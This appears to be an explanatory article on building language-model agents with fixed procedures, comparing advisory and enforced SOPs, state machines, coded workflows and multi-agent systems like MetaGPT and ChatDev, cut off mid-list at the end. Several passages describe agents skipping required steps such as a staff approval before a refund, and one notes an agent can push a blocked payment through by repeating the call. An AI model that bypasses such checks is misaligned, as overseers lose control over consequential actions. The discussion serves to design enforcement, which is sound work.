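# Standard operating procedures and fixed workflows for language-model agents

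## What is a fixed workflow, and how does it differ from an autonomous agent?

A fixed workflow is a program in which a developer sets the order of the steps in advance and a language model does some of the work within them. In an autonomous agent, the model repeatedly chooses the next step until the task ends or something stops it. Both are used for tasks with several steps, such as settling an insurance claim or refunding a purchase. In many systems that companies run, the developer decides some of the steps and the model decides others.

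A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one fragment at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing until most of its continuations are sensible. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known product of this kind. On its own, a language model can only write. It can write to a customer that her refund is on its way, but it can't issue the refund.

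Tool calls let a language model use outside software. A developer gives the model a list of functions, with a short description of each and the inputs it needs. The model can then reply with a request in a fixed format that names a function and supplies its inputs, such as a request to look up order 4471. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch information from tools that act, for instance by sending an email or changing a record. The distinction matters because a mistaken action, such as a wrong payment, can lose money, while a mistaken lookup usually wastes only a little time.

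An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. LangChain's *LangGraph* (2024), the announcement of a programming library for building agents, describes the simplest version. The harness calls the model, which either asks for an action or answers the user. If the model asks for an action, the harness carries it out and calls the model again. *SOPBench* (2025), a test of how well agents follow procedures, defines the same loop formally. The agent's environment is in some state, which for a shop is mostly the contents of its database. At each step the agent chooses an action (one tool, with its inputs), and the environment returns an observation and moves to a new state. This is written T: S × A → S × O, where S is the set of states, A the actions and O the observations. The formula leaves the order of actions open, and a procedure restricts that order to some degree.

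The loop also needs a way to end. OpenAI lists the usual exits as a final answer in a set format, an error, or a maximum number of turns. Developers sometimes leave out the turn limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 confirmed endless loops in 47 of the 6,549 agent projects it checked with an automatic scanner. In every case, the code set no firm limit on the repeating path. The affected projects are less than 1% of the total, but this is a minimum because a scanner can miss loops.

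Organisations used standard operating procedures (SOPs) to make people's work predictable long before language-model agents existed. An SOP is a set of written, step-by-step instructions for handling one kind of case. According to *Compile, Then Page* (2026), banks, clinics and service desks use SOPs to set down what staff must do, what they must verify first and when they must refuse. However, *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) cites research on human organisations in which strict checklists made work more consistent but left workers less able to catch mistakes in the checklist itself.

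### The open-ended agents of 2023

The first language-model agents to become widely known followed no set procedure. In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop and let it split a goal into its own tasks. It would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set", according to the project's description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*. BabyAGI, a similar program by Yohei Nakajima, spread at about the same time. Both programs disappointed users. They repeated the same subtasks, which developers put down to poor memory of what they had already done, and they drifted off course because each step built on the unchecked output of the one before. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware spent a couple of weeks with both in April 2023 and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". Researchers made rules for handling agents that looped. *AgentBench*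 (2023) had a category for runs that hit the turn limit or kept repeating themselves, and the evaluators in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) ended a run once the agent kept issuing near-identical commands. *GAIA* (2023), a set of questions that are easy for people but need web searches and other tools, called AutoGPT's results disappointing. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports that AutoGPT answered 15.05 percent of GAIA's easiest questions, 0.63 percent of the middle group and none of the hardest, while humans answered 93.9, 91.8 and 87.3 percent. GPT-4 without tools did slightly better than AutoGPT on the middle group, at 1.89 percent.

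Many builders concluded that they had left too much of the planning to the model. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Agents*, argued that frameworks relying wholly on the model to plan and act gave random results that varied between runs, and proposed SOPs as the remedy. Their SOP is a graph. Each state stands for a situation the agent may meet and has its own instructions and tools, and rules govern the moves between states. LangChain reported in January 2024 that companies putting agents into production often needed more control, for example to force the agent to use a particular tool first, and it built its library around "state machines" for that purpose. Agents have improved since then. By October 2025 the best agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 64.8 percent of GAIA's 165 public questions. AutoGPT's scores came from different questions, so comparing the two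 gives only a rough idea of the gain. Agents also still sometimes loop. In tests that *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes, one model made the identical tool call three or more times in a row in 12.4 percent of its samples, and another did so in 28.9 percent.

### Who chooses the next step

By late 2024 people were using "agent" for free-running loops, state machines and almost anything else with a model in it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang in December 2024, draws the distinction that most builders now cite. It divides "agentic systems" by architecture into workflows, where models and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths", and agents, where models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The software developer Simon Willison, in a commentary of the same title,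 welcomed the explicit definitions because most people who said "agent" seemed to assume that everyone else shared their definition.

OpenAI's guide uses the word "workflow" differently, to mean the sequence of steps that will meet the user's goal, such as booking a table or resolving a complaint. An OpenAI agent therefore carries out a workflow, which makes little sense in Anthropic's vocabulary. The two companies disagree less than this difference in terms suggests, because OpenAI also does not call an application an agent unless its model controls how the work proceeds.

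*Workflow vs. Agent*, an essay on the Hugging Face site, also distinguishes workflows from agents by what controls the next action while the system is running. Several models playing manager, engineer and tester are still a workflow if a developer has listed every branch and stopping point beforehand, however much the models talk to each other. Loops don't distinguish the two, since a workflow can also retry a step as often as its code allows. The system is an agent if the model can choose a next action that nobody listed in advance.

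Few systems are purely fixed workflows or purely autonomous agents. LangGraph's state machines have "conditional edges", where a function, often one that calls a model, selects the next step from a list the developer wrote. An agent with a hard rule such as "stop after the same tool fails three times" contains a small piece of fixed workflow. *Workflow vs. Agent* treats the distinction as a spectrum, which seems right, though that leaves the practical question of where a given procedure sits on it.

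### One refund under three degrees of constraint

A small example makes the positions concrete. Suppose that a shop has this procedure for refunds:

1. Find the customer's order.
2. Check that the order is under 30 days old. If it is not, refuse.
3. If the sum is over 200 dollars, ask a member of staff to approve it.
4. Pay the refund.
5. Notify the customer.

The approval step is a common precaution. OpenAI's guide lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a human until the builders have reason to trust the agent. Suppose a customer writes that her headphones have stopped working and she wants her money back. She paid 340 dollars for them twelve days ago, so the shop owes her a refund, but someone must approve it first.

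The loosest arrangement is an advisory procedure. The developer pastes the five lines into the model's instructions, gives it tools for looking up orders, requesting approval, paying and sending messages, and starts the loop. *Compile, Then Page* calls this the dominant practice. In a good run, the model looks up the order, sees the date and the price, requests approval, pays and writes to the customer. Because it can see the whole procedure, it can return to an earlier step, notice that two lines conflict, or respond if the customer says halfway through that she would prefer a replacement. But the payment tool is available from the first turn, so only the model's reading of line 3 prevents an unapproved payment of 340 dollars. There may also be no record of the age check, since comparing two dates takes no tool call.

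In an enforced procedure, software outside the model controls the order of steps. Schabert and Peters distinguish enforced from advisory procedures in this way. Their server gives the model one instruction at a time over the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, and releases the next only after the model reports the result of the current one. The model working on the headphones would first see only the instruction to find the order. It would still decide how to search and how to interpret the results, but not which step comes next. If the server relies only on the model's report, a model that reported an age check it never made would still receive the next instruction.

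Other builders let the model see the whole text and check its actions instead. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests a refund case in which company policy requires the agent to offer a service credit once before refunding any money. Agents that received the policy only as text recorded that offer in 20 of 30 trials under each of two set-ups, and in 14 of 30 under a third that split the work among several agents. The samples are small, but at least a third of the runs in each set-up skipped a required step. The enforced version adds a rule to the software that routes tool calls, so that the refund function cannot run until the earlier steps have taken place. For the headphones, the equivalent rule would block any payment over 200 dollars without an approval on record. It would have to take the price and date from the order database, because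 a rule that relied on the model's own statement of the price would in effect be advisory.

Either kind of enforcement controls the sequence of the steps, but not how well the model does each one. The model could still pick the wrong customer order, or describe the case to the member of staff so badly that she approves something she shouldn't.

The tightest arrangement drops the agent loop. Ordinary code runs the procedure and calls the model only inside single steps, where it needs something that code does badly, such as reading a customer's message. In outline:

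```
number = MODEL("Which order is this message about?", message)
order = look_up(number)

if order.age_in_days >= 30:
    send(MODEL("Write a polite refusal.", order))
    stop

if order.price > 200 and not staff_approves(order):
    hand_to_staff(order)
    stop

pay(order.price)
send(MODEL("Tell the customer the refund is paid.", order))
```

This is nearly the simplest form of what Anthropic calls a workflow. The model reads one message and writes another. It isn't given the procedure, has no tools and cannot pay anybody, so an unapproved payment of 340 dollars could happen only through a bug in the code or a staff member's carelessness. The model can still misread which order the customer means. If she asks for a replacement, the program has no step for that and will refund her instead.

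Shops can also mix these arrangements. *Workflow vs. Agent* describes a larger workflow that sends simple refunds through a script like this one and passes the rest to an agent, which can discuss the problem with the customer. Alternatively, a support agent can converse freely and have a single refund tool that runs the entire script, including the approval step. The model then chooses whether to start a refund, but the script determines the steps that follow.

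## How is a procedure built into an agent?

Builders can paste a procedure into the model's instructions, write it entirely as code, or use one of several techniques in between. The techniques in between differ mainly in how much they let the model choose the next step. Most designers compare their systems with ReAct, a plain agent loop in which the model writes a short thought before each action and works under the same instructions throughout.

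### The model picks each step while something else keeps watch

*Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) describes an agent built at the online retailer Flipkart to answer its sellers' support questions. The procedure is ordinary text, with indents to mark the branches. At each turn, a model reads that text and a log of what has happened so far, then names the next action. Software matches the name to the nearest entry in a fixed list, so the agent can't take an action outside the list, though it may still take a wrong one. The software also ends the conversation once the agent has repeated an action more than twice. Without that limit, if a seller kept typing an invalid product number, the agent could keep asking for it indefinitely, because asking again is the sensible next step each time.

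A design this loose works only as well as the model chooses each next step. Kulkarni generated 220 test conversations containing 1,221 decisions and marked them by hand. GPT-3.5 chose the right next step 56.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did so 97.8 percent of the time.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) leaves the agent nearly as free but adds a second model, the verifier, to track progress through the procedure. Before the agent starts work, a language model converts the company's policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition for completion. Each time the customer writes, the verifier reads the conversation and the tool results, then moves along the graph from the last recorded step until it reaches one whose condition isn't met. It sends that step to the agent as guidance. Ordinary code stores the position between turns, so the system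 doesn't rely on a model to keep track of it.

For the 340-dollar headphones from the previous section, the verifier would find that the agent had located the order and that the database confirmed its age. It would stop at the missing staff approval and tell the agent to request it. In this mode, which Kang and colleagues call advisory, the agent can ignore that instruction. If it tries to pay anyway, the software removes the call and runs the verifier again, but it does this only once per customer message. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get the payment through by immediately repeating it.

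The guidance still helped a great deal where the order of steps matters. Kang and colleagues tested it on τ²-bench, in which simulated customers bring airline, shop and telephone-service problems to an agent that has a written policy. They ran each task four times and counted it as passed only if the agent succeeded every time. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the average share of tasks that passed rose from 42 percent under ReAct to 62 percent with the guidance. Telephone support rose from 19 to 61 percent and airline tasks from 46 to 62. Shop tasks went from 60 to 61 percent, which could easily be chance. Kang and colleagues found that 54 percent of the requirements in the telephone policy prescribe an order, against less than 5 percent in the other two. A customer whose phone has no signal needs a diagnosis, then an instruction, then a test of whether the instruction worked, and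 doing these out of order often fails.

Giving an agent a better-organised copy of the rules is evidently not enough to make it reliable. An ablation test on 40 of the telephone tasks measured the effect of removing one part at a time. ReAct alone succeeded in all four attempts on 25 percent of the tasks. Putting the graph into the agent's own instructions, with no verifier, raised this to 32.5 percent, and a verifier that read the original policy text instead of the graph reached 35 percent. The graph and the verifier together reached 67.5 percent. On shop tasks, the graph alone made the agent worse, at 35 percent against 57.5 percent for ReAct.

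The verifier is itself a language model and makes mistakes. Of 18 failures that Kang and colleagues traced, 10 came from the verifier sending the customer to a human too soon. The verifier also adds about 40 cents to the cost of each conversation. Kang and colleagues prove that even a verifier that never errs can guarantee the procedure is followed only if it checks before every action that could be the agent's first departure from it. Their verifier runs only when the customer writes and when the software intercepts a call, so a wrong instruction that the agent gives between those moments reaches the customer unchecked.

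### Limiting the steps that are open

A stricter design can withhold the tools for steps that aren't due yet. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2025) do this with a decision graph in *SOP-Agent*. Because procedures differ between firms and keep changing, they wanted to avoid writing a separate program for each company's procedure, which they consider worthwhile only for tasks in great demand, such as the programming work that the MetaGPT system automates.

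In one system, a person writes the procedure as plain-language lines of the form "if this, do that", and the software turns them into a graph. Each node is an action, and each link carries a condition or the word "always". At every step the software shows the model only the actions directly below its current position, with their conditions, and gives it only the functions that those actions use. The software identifies which branch the model has taken from the function it calls. When two branches use the same function, that call would be ambiguous, so the software first offers dummy functions that stand for the branches.

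In the refund example, a model that had just found the order might choose among three branches: refuse if the order is too old, request approval if it costs over 200 dollars, and otherwise pay. The model could no longer pay before looking up the order. But it still decides which condition holds, and the payment function is available at this step because some customers should be paid. If the model misreads the price, it can still pay 340 dollars without approval.

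Ye and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 on ALFWorld, a text game of 134 household chores such as finding an apple, heating it and putting it on a table. Without worked examples in its instructions, their agent completed 80.6 percent of the chores, compared with 48.5 percent for AutoGPT in its own evaluation. With worked examples, their agent completed 88.8 percent and ReAct completed 84.3 percent. When the chore was to examine an object under a desk lamp, the agent often picked up the lamp instead of the object the procedure specified. Restricting which functions the agent can call can't prevent this, because picking up either one uses the same "take" function.

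Ye and colleagues tested their agent on 50 customer-service procedures from five industries, running each one 100 times. It made exactly the right sequence of calls in 99.8 percent of runs, compared with 67.4 percent for ReAct, which was given the same procedures as bullet points. I would discount the comparison heavily, because Ye and colleagues wrote the test themselves and revised its procedures by hand until GPT-4 could follow them. They also left out loops and any function that needs an input. They acknowledge that this biases the comparison.

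Constrained decoding acts on the text as the model produces it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the general method, in which a program sets the probability of any token that would break a rule to zero and the model picks from the rest. The rule usually concerns format, such as requiring a well-formed tool call, but it can also encode a procedure. FLAP, a 2024 algorithm that Kang and colleagues list among the workflow-following systems, uses constrained decoding to keep a model's plans to a prescribed order of steps and tool calls, looking ahead to where each candidate continuation would lead. It needs no retraining when the procedure changes. With FLAP, models of about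 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) performed on a par with models of 30 to 40 billion.

Blocking tokens can push a model into an answer it would not otherwise have given. Suppose the rule currently allows the tools `request_approval` and `refund_refuse` but not `refund_pay`. A model that is about to pay writes "refund_", which is allowed because `refund_refuse` starts that way. The rule then blocks "pay", leaving "refuse" as the only ending, and the agent turns down a customer whom the shop owes money. *AdapTrack* (2025) addresses this problem by letting the program back up and choose again when the rule has blocked a large share of the options. In one test on several models that write code, it produced correct function calls up to 361 percent more often than plain constrained decoding, depending on the model.

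### A state machine for the refund

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, build agents as finite-state machines, much like the graphs of states and rules that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. A StateFlow machine has a set of states S, a start state s₀ and a set of final states F. Γ is the set of possible messages, and Γ* is the history, meaning all the messages so far. Each state has a list of output functions, and each of these reads the history and adds one message to it, which may be a fixed prompt, a model's reply or a tool's result. A transition function then picks the next state from the current state and the history:

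δ : S × Γ* → S

The transition function can be a simple text match, such as "go to the Error state if the result contains the word 'error'", or a call that asks a model whether the problem is solved. The developer decides for each transition whether a rule or a model chooses the next state. A counter limits the number of transitions. Within each state, the model works from instructions written only for that state.

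The shop's refund procedure becomes the following table. Software makes every check in it, using the shop's own records.

| State | Permitted tool | Check | Next state | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find order | Order lookup | The database returns one order in this customer's name | Check age | Ask her for the order number; after two attempts, Hand to staff |
| Check age | None | The order is under 30 days old | Check price | Refuse |
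| Check price | None | The database gives a price | Pay if 200 dollars or less, otherwise Get approval | Hand to staff |
| Get approval | Approval request | A record shows that staff approved this order and this sum | Pay | Hand to staff |
| Pay | Payment | The payment system confirms the refund | Notify | Look up whether the money went out; if unclear, Hand to staff |
| Notify | Customer message | The message went out | End | Send again once, then Hand to staff |
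| Refuse | Customer message | The message went out | End | Send again once, then Hand to staff |
| Hand to staff | Staff transfer | A member of staff accepts the case | End | Alert the shift manager |

The headphones case passes through the states Find order, Check age, Check price, Get approval, Pay and Notify. The model finds the order number in the customer's message and writes both the request to staff and the final message to the customer. It doesn't judge whether the price, 340, is more than 200. It can't call the payment tool early, because that tool is available only in the Pay state, which the agent can enter only with a low price or a recorded approval.

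Failures need the most thought. If the payment system doesn't respond, the money may or may not have gone out, and a machine that simply retries might pay twice. Wu and colleagues tested a machine in which a model answered questions by querying a database. It listed the tables, inspected the relevant ones, wrote a query and verified the result, with a separate Error state for queries that failed. Removing the Error state lowered the success rate from 63.7 to 58.8 percent. Removing the state for inspecting the tables lowered it slightly more, while removing the verification state lowered it by only about 1.5 points. The machine entered the Error state on 20 percent of the hardest questions and 9 percent of the easy ones.

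They ran 1,034 such database questions on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from late 2023:

| Method | GPT-3.5, solved | GPT-3.5, cost | GPT-4, solved | GPT-4, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | $17.70 | 60.2% | $147 |
| ReAct with the better order written into its prompt | 57.7% | $18.10 | 57.9% | $141 |
| StateFlow | 63.7% | $3.82 | 69.3% | $36 |

The middle row is the most useful because the model gets much the same procedure as text. The text version helped GPT-3.5 and slightly hurt GPT-4, and the state machine did better than the text version with both. Most of the saving came from shorter prompts. ReAct's prompt, which included four worked examples, had 2,043 tokens that the model had to process again at every turn, while the longest StateFlow instruction had 400.

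On ALFWorld with GPT-3.5, StateFlow completed 83.3 percent of the chores and ReAct completed 55.5 percent. Most of StateFlow's remaining failures happened in the state where the model has to find the right object, even though the sequence of states was correct. The model guessed the wrong location, picked up the wrong object, or kept revisiting the same places. The models tested are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of how much a state machine would help a current one.

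### Code that holds every loop and branch

Prompt chaining is one of several patterns Anthropic describes for building workflows in code. The code makes a fixed sequence of model calls, each working on the previous call's output, and can check the results between calls. For example, one call writes an outline, code checks it against certain criteria, and a second call writes the document. Each call has an easier task, but the whole sequence takes longer. The refund script in the previous section is a short chain with checks for age and price.

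Routing sorts each message before it is processed. A model or an ordinary classifier decides whether the message is a general question, a refund request or a technical problem, and code sends it to a separate process with its own prompt and tools. Developers can then improve the handling of refunds without making the answers to technical questions worse, which may happen when a single prompt covers everything. A router can also send easy questions to a cheaper model. Routing depends on accurate sorting, because a refund request sent to technical support will be handled by the wrong procedure. Anthropic recommends both patterns based on its work with customers but gives no measurements for either.

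Some of Anthropic's other patterns fix less in advance. In one, a model splits the task into parts and hands them to other model calls, which suits a programming change when the number of files to edit is unknown at the start. In another, one call writes a draft and a second criticises it, and the code repeats both steps until the draft is good enough.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that a program should normally control an agent's work wherever the structure of the task is known. Looping, branching and keeping steps in order each have one correct execution, which a programming language carries out exactly. A language model is useful for work that has no single correct output, such as summarising a text or judging a complaint. But a model samples all its output from a probability distribution, including its choice of the next step. When the model runs the loop,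 the control flow of the whole task is therefore a series of random draws, though most are very likely to come out right.

Their example is a task with eight web pages. The agent must fetch each page, summarise it and then write a report. A model in charge of the loop may fetch the first page again, skip the fifth, or start the report too early. A program can't do any of these things:

```
summaries = []
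for page in eight_pages:
    summaries.append(MODEL("Summarise this page.", fetch(page)))

report = MODEL("Write a report from these summaries.", summaries)
```

The usual remedies, they argue, make such mistakes rarer without ruling them out. Better instructions raise the chance that the model follows the procedure. Retries help too, but when the model decides whether to retry, that decision is one more draw. Constrained decoding can force the model to name a next step in a valid format, but the step may still be the wrong one. (A rule that also encodes the order, as FLAP's does, answers part of this last objection, though the model can still choose the wrong branch.)

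An agent that runs its own loop also has to reread its whole history at every turn to work out where it is, so its input grows with every step. In the paper's design, each model call receives the chain of functions that led to it, plus short summaries of the branches that have finished. The input then grows with how deeply the calls nest, so a task of 50 steps need not require more input per call than a task of five.

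A procedure written as a program can still be flexible. The program can prompt the model to choose the next stage, then follow the matching branch if the developer has written one. It can also run an open-ended search, such as a hunt for security flaws, as a loop with a maximum number of steps, in which the model chooses each step and the program controls when to stop.

### Twenty decisions at 99 percent

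Qi and colleagues give no figure for how quickly these errors add up, but we can estimate it by assuming that decisions are independent. A model that makes each of n decisions correctly with probability p then gets all of them right with probability pⁿ. The eight-page task involves about 18 decisions: eight to fetch, eight to summarise, one to write the report and one to stop. If we round this up to 20, a model that is right 99 percent of the time completes about 82 percent of runs without a mistake (0.99²⁰). With 100 decisions, this falls to 37 percent.

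The assumption that mistakes are independent has a limited effect here. Real mistakes cluster because some cases are harder than others, so more of the mistakes fall in the same runs and more runs are clean. In Kang and colleagues' shop tasks, ReAct succeeded in 80 percent of single runs. If every task were equally hard and the runs independent, it would have succeeded four times out of four on 41 percent of tasks, but it did so on 60 percent. If each of 20 decisions is wrong 1 percent of the time, the share of clean runs must lie between 80 percent, when no two mistakes fall in the same run, and 99 percent, when they always do. Independent mistakes would give 82 percent, which is close to the worst case.

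The assumption that a mistake is final is a bigger problem for the argument, because agents often notice and repair their mistakes. Kulkarni's agent was never told which step to go back to after a failure. When a lookup failed, it tried again, and when the lookup reported an invalid product number, it went back and asked the seller for another. Anthropic lists error recovery among the abilities that brought agents into practical use, and stresses that an agent needs real results from its surroundings at each step to judge its progress. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, each decision has a 0.01 × (1 − r) chance of leaving lasting damage. About 90 percent of 20-decision runs end well if the agent repairs half of its mistakes, and 98 percent do if it repairs nine in ten.

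An agent can only repair mistakes it notices, however, and many departures from a procedure give no signal. A failed lookup returns an error message, but when an agent skips an approval, the payment goes through as normal. Kang and colleagues found that among telephone-support runs in which ReAct reached the correct final result, only 35 percent had carried out every required step in order. An agent that judged its progress by results would have seen nothing to repair in the other 65 percent. The compounding argument is therefore weak for tasks where only the outcome counts, strong for procedures whose steps matter in themselves, such as an identity check or an approval, and strongest where the mistake can't be undone.

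Code control also does not improve the quality of each step. The loop above guarantees eight summaries, but if each is sound 99 percent of the time, all eight are sound in about 92 percent of runs.

Qi and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a real computer desktop. Their program, calling Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8 percent of tasks within 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, the same model scored 72.1 percent and the best listed system 80.4 percent, each with up to 100 steps. These figures cover only the three groups of tasks that their agent was built for. The researchers took the other scores from the leaderboard instead of running those systems themselves, so differences in tools or in how the agents read the screen could explain part of the gap. A fairer test would give the same model the same tools and change only whether the program or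 the model runs the loop. The researchers limit their claim to tasks with a known structure, and accept that brainstorming, or research with no set stages, may go better with the model in charge.

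## Did giving teams of agents a company's procedures help?

The designs in the previous section give a procedure to one agent, but in 2023 two research groups gave one to a team. Each group built a simulated software company in which agents play different staff members and work in an order the researchers fixed in advance. Both groups reported large gains over earlier systems. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the procedure, because the systems also used longer prompts, more model calls and automatic checks of the code.

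### MetaGPT's assembly line

Human software firms use SOPs to settle who is responsible for what, and what each person must hand to the next. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, copied this arrangement. The user types a short request, such as one for a drawing program, and five agents work on it in order:

1. The product manager writes a requirements document, with goals, short statements of what users want to do, and a comparison with rival products.
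2. The architect turns the requirements into a design, which lists the files to write and describes how the parts of the program call each other.
3. The project manager splits the design into tasks, usually one for each file.
4. The engineer writes the code.
5. The tester writes tests for the code and fixes the bugs they reveal.

Each agent has its own instructions and tools. The product manager can search the web, for example, and the engineer can run code.

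The agents hand over documents in a set format instead of chatting. Hong and colleagues compare free conversation to the game of telephone, where a message gets distorted as it passes from person to person. They also wanted to prevent small talk, such as one agent asking another whether it has had lunch.

The agents post all their documents to a shared message board. Each role watches the board for the kinds of document it needs and starts only when everything it depends on has arrived. The architect, for example, waits for the requirements document and can mostly ignore what the tester writes. No agent chooses who works next, so MetaGPT is a workflow in Anthropic's sense, although each role runs a small ReAct loop within its own step.

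MetaGPT also tests code while the engineer agent is writing it. In early versions, the agents reviewed code only by reading it, and they missed errors. Hong and colleagues therefore had the engineer write and run unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of the code. If a test fails, the engineer compares the error with the requirements and the design, then corrects the code. This loop ends when the tests pass or after three retries. A single agent could run the same loop, which matters for interpreting MetaGPT's results.

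### ChatDev's conversations

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, also fixed the order of work but let the agents talk. Their company of agents designs, codes and tests software in five subtasks, each handled by two agents. One gives instructions and the other proposes solutions. For example, a reviewer points out an endless loop and a programmer removes it. They talk until they agree, until ten rounds have passed, or until two successive revisions have left the code unchanged.

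Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase, so the agents do not have to reread every earlier conversation. To discourage guessing, Qian and colleagues also have the answering agent first ask for details, such as the exact name of a library the code needs.

MetaGPT and ChatDev both follow a fixed procedure. They differ mainly in whether the agents exchange documents or hold conversations, so comparing them can't show whether a fixed procedure is better than none.

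### Each group found its own system better

Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT and ChatDev on seven small programs, such as a snake game, and had people grade each result from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. MetaGPT's programs needed an average of 0.83 corrections by hand, and ChatDev's needed 2.5. MetaGPT used 62 percent more tokens but finished sooner and wrote more than three times as much code. Hong and colleagues call MetaGPT more productive because it used fewer tokens per line of code. Longer programs tend to do better on that measure, but they are not necessarily better programs.

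Qian and colleagues got the opposite result. They ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on GPT-3.5, using requests from a set of 1,200 they had assembled themselves. About 88 percent of ChatDev's programs ran, against 41 percent of MetaGPT's. Human judges comparing the programs in pairs preferred ChatDev's 88 percent of the time and MetaGPT's 8 percent.

The choice of model probably explains some of the disagreement. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on five of their tasks, MetaGPT's average grade fell from 3.8 to 2.8. But it would be unwise to rely on either ranking, since each group tested its own product using tasks and measures it had chosen.

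The more useful comparison in Qian and colleagues' test is with GPT-Engineer, in which one agent writes the whole program in a single step. Their quality score, from 0 to 1, multiplies measures of whether the code is complete, whether it runs, and how closely it matches the request. ChatDev scored 0.40, MetaGPT 0.15 and GPT-Engineer 0.14. MetaGPT's five roles therefore barely improved quality over GPT-Engineer on this test, though it used about four times as many tokens and took ten times as long.

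### What the published tests isolate

MetaGPT differs from a single prompt in at least four ways: the order of the steps, the structured documents, the executable tests and the number of model calls. Hong and colleagues tried to measure the value of the roles by removing some of them on two programming tasks:

| Roles present | Grade (1 to 4) | Corrections by hand | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
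| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

Adding roles clearly went with better programs, but with only two tasks, the jump from 2.5 to 4.0 could come from one or two lucky runs. The larger problem is that removing the architect also removes a step, a document and the model calls that produced it. To separate these effects, a test could have one agent write the same documents in the same order, or give a team without set documents the same number of calls. The table also leaves out the tester, so it gives no evidence about that role.

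Hong and colleagues cleanly isolated the effect of only one part of MetaGPT, the engineer's test loop. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, the loop added 4.2 points, bringing the score to 85.9 percent. On MBPP, a similar set of 427, it added 5.4 points, bringing the score to 87.7 percent.

MetaGPT without the loop therefore scored about 81.7 percent on HumanEval. Hong and colleagues compare their system with the 67 percent that OpenAI had published for GPT-4, which makes the roles and documents look valuable. In an appendix, however, they report running GPT-4 alone. It averaged 72 percent when they sent it the bare exercise, 80 percent when they told it to reply only with code, and 81 percent when a script extracted the code from its reply. The company without its test loop did about as well as one model with slightly tidier output. (The GPT-4 versions may have differed, so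 a small real gain is possible.)

HumanEval is a poor test of a company's procedures because each exercise asks for one function and already includes a specification, which leaves a product manager little to do. On the seven larger programs, MetaGPT's average grade was 3.67 even without the test loop, well above ChatDev's 2.25, and the documents are a plausible reason. But without the loop, its programs needed 2.25 corrections by hand on average, close to ChatDev's 2.5. With the loop, they needed 0.83.

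Qian and colleagues also tested ChatDev with parts removed. Stopping after the first coding step lowered the quality score from 0.40 to 0.25. Removing the role descriptions from the agents' instructions lowered it more, to 0.22, even though every phase still ran in order. A programmer agent whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces built programs with windows and buttons, while one without that line wrote text-only programs. A role of this kind is partly just an extra instruction about what to build, which anyone could add to a single agent's prompt.

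### Why teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) observed that teams of agents often gain very little on popular benchmarks. To find out why, they analysed 150 traces, which are full logs of what the agents wrote and did, and listed 14 kinds of failure. Several people labelled the same traces separately and revised the definitions until they largely agreed. Their final Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give. A language model then used the list to label a larger set, and its labels matched the human ones somewhat less closely (kappa 0.77). The resulting collection has more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev.

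The largest group of failures, over 40 percent, came from how the builders had set the system up. Agents ignored task requirements, forgot their role or didn't know when to stop. The most common single failure, at about 16 percent, was repeating a completed step. About a third of failures arose between agents, for example when one ignored what another had told it or failed to ask for clarification. In the rest, the team stopped too early or checked its work badly.

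A fixed order of roles evidently doesn't prevent these failures. MetaGPT's message board controls when the architect starts, but it doesn't check that the architect's design meets the customer's requirements. Repeated steps are easier to prevent, with a counter or a state machine around each agent.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev. They rewrote the role instructions, for instance so that a junior agent could no longer end a discussion with its superior. On a small set of programming tasks, this raised the success rate from 25 to 34.4 percent. A deeper change to how the team checked its work raised it to 40.6 percent. Even then, the system failed on most of the tasks. Cemri and colleagues concluded that fixing the failures would require more complex solutions than better role descriptions.

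These frequencies apply to teams like MetaGPT, in which one program runs all the agents and they share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep their information private from each other. Some failures on the 2025 list, including repeated steps, have no counterpart in that paper, and it adds new ones, such as an agent never finding out that another agent has the ability the task needs.

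### The 2023 pipeline on other kinds of work

MetaGPT's procedure describes how to write a new program from scratch. In May 2026 Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, ran it on three tasks of other kinds:

- **Data analysis:** agents had to find three planted patterns in 400 simulated employee records whose column names were deliberately obscure.
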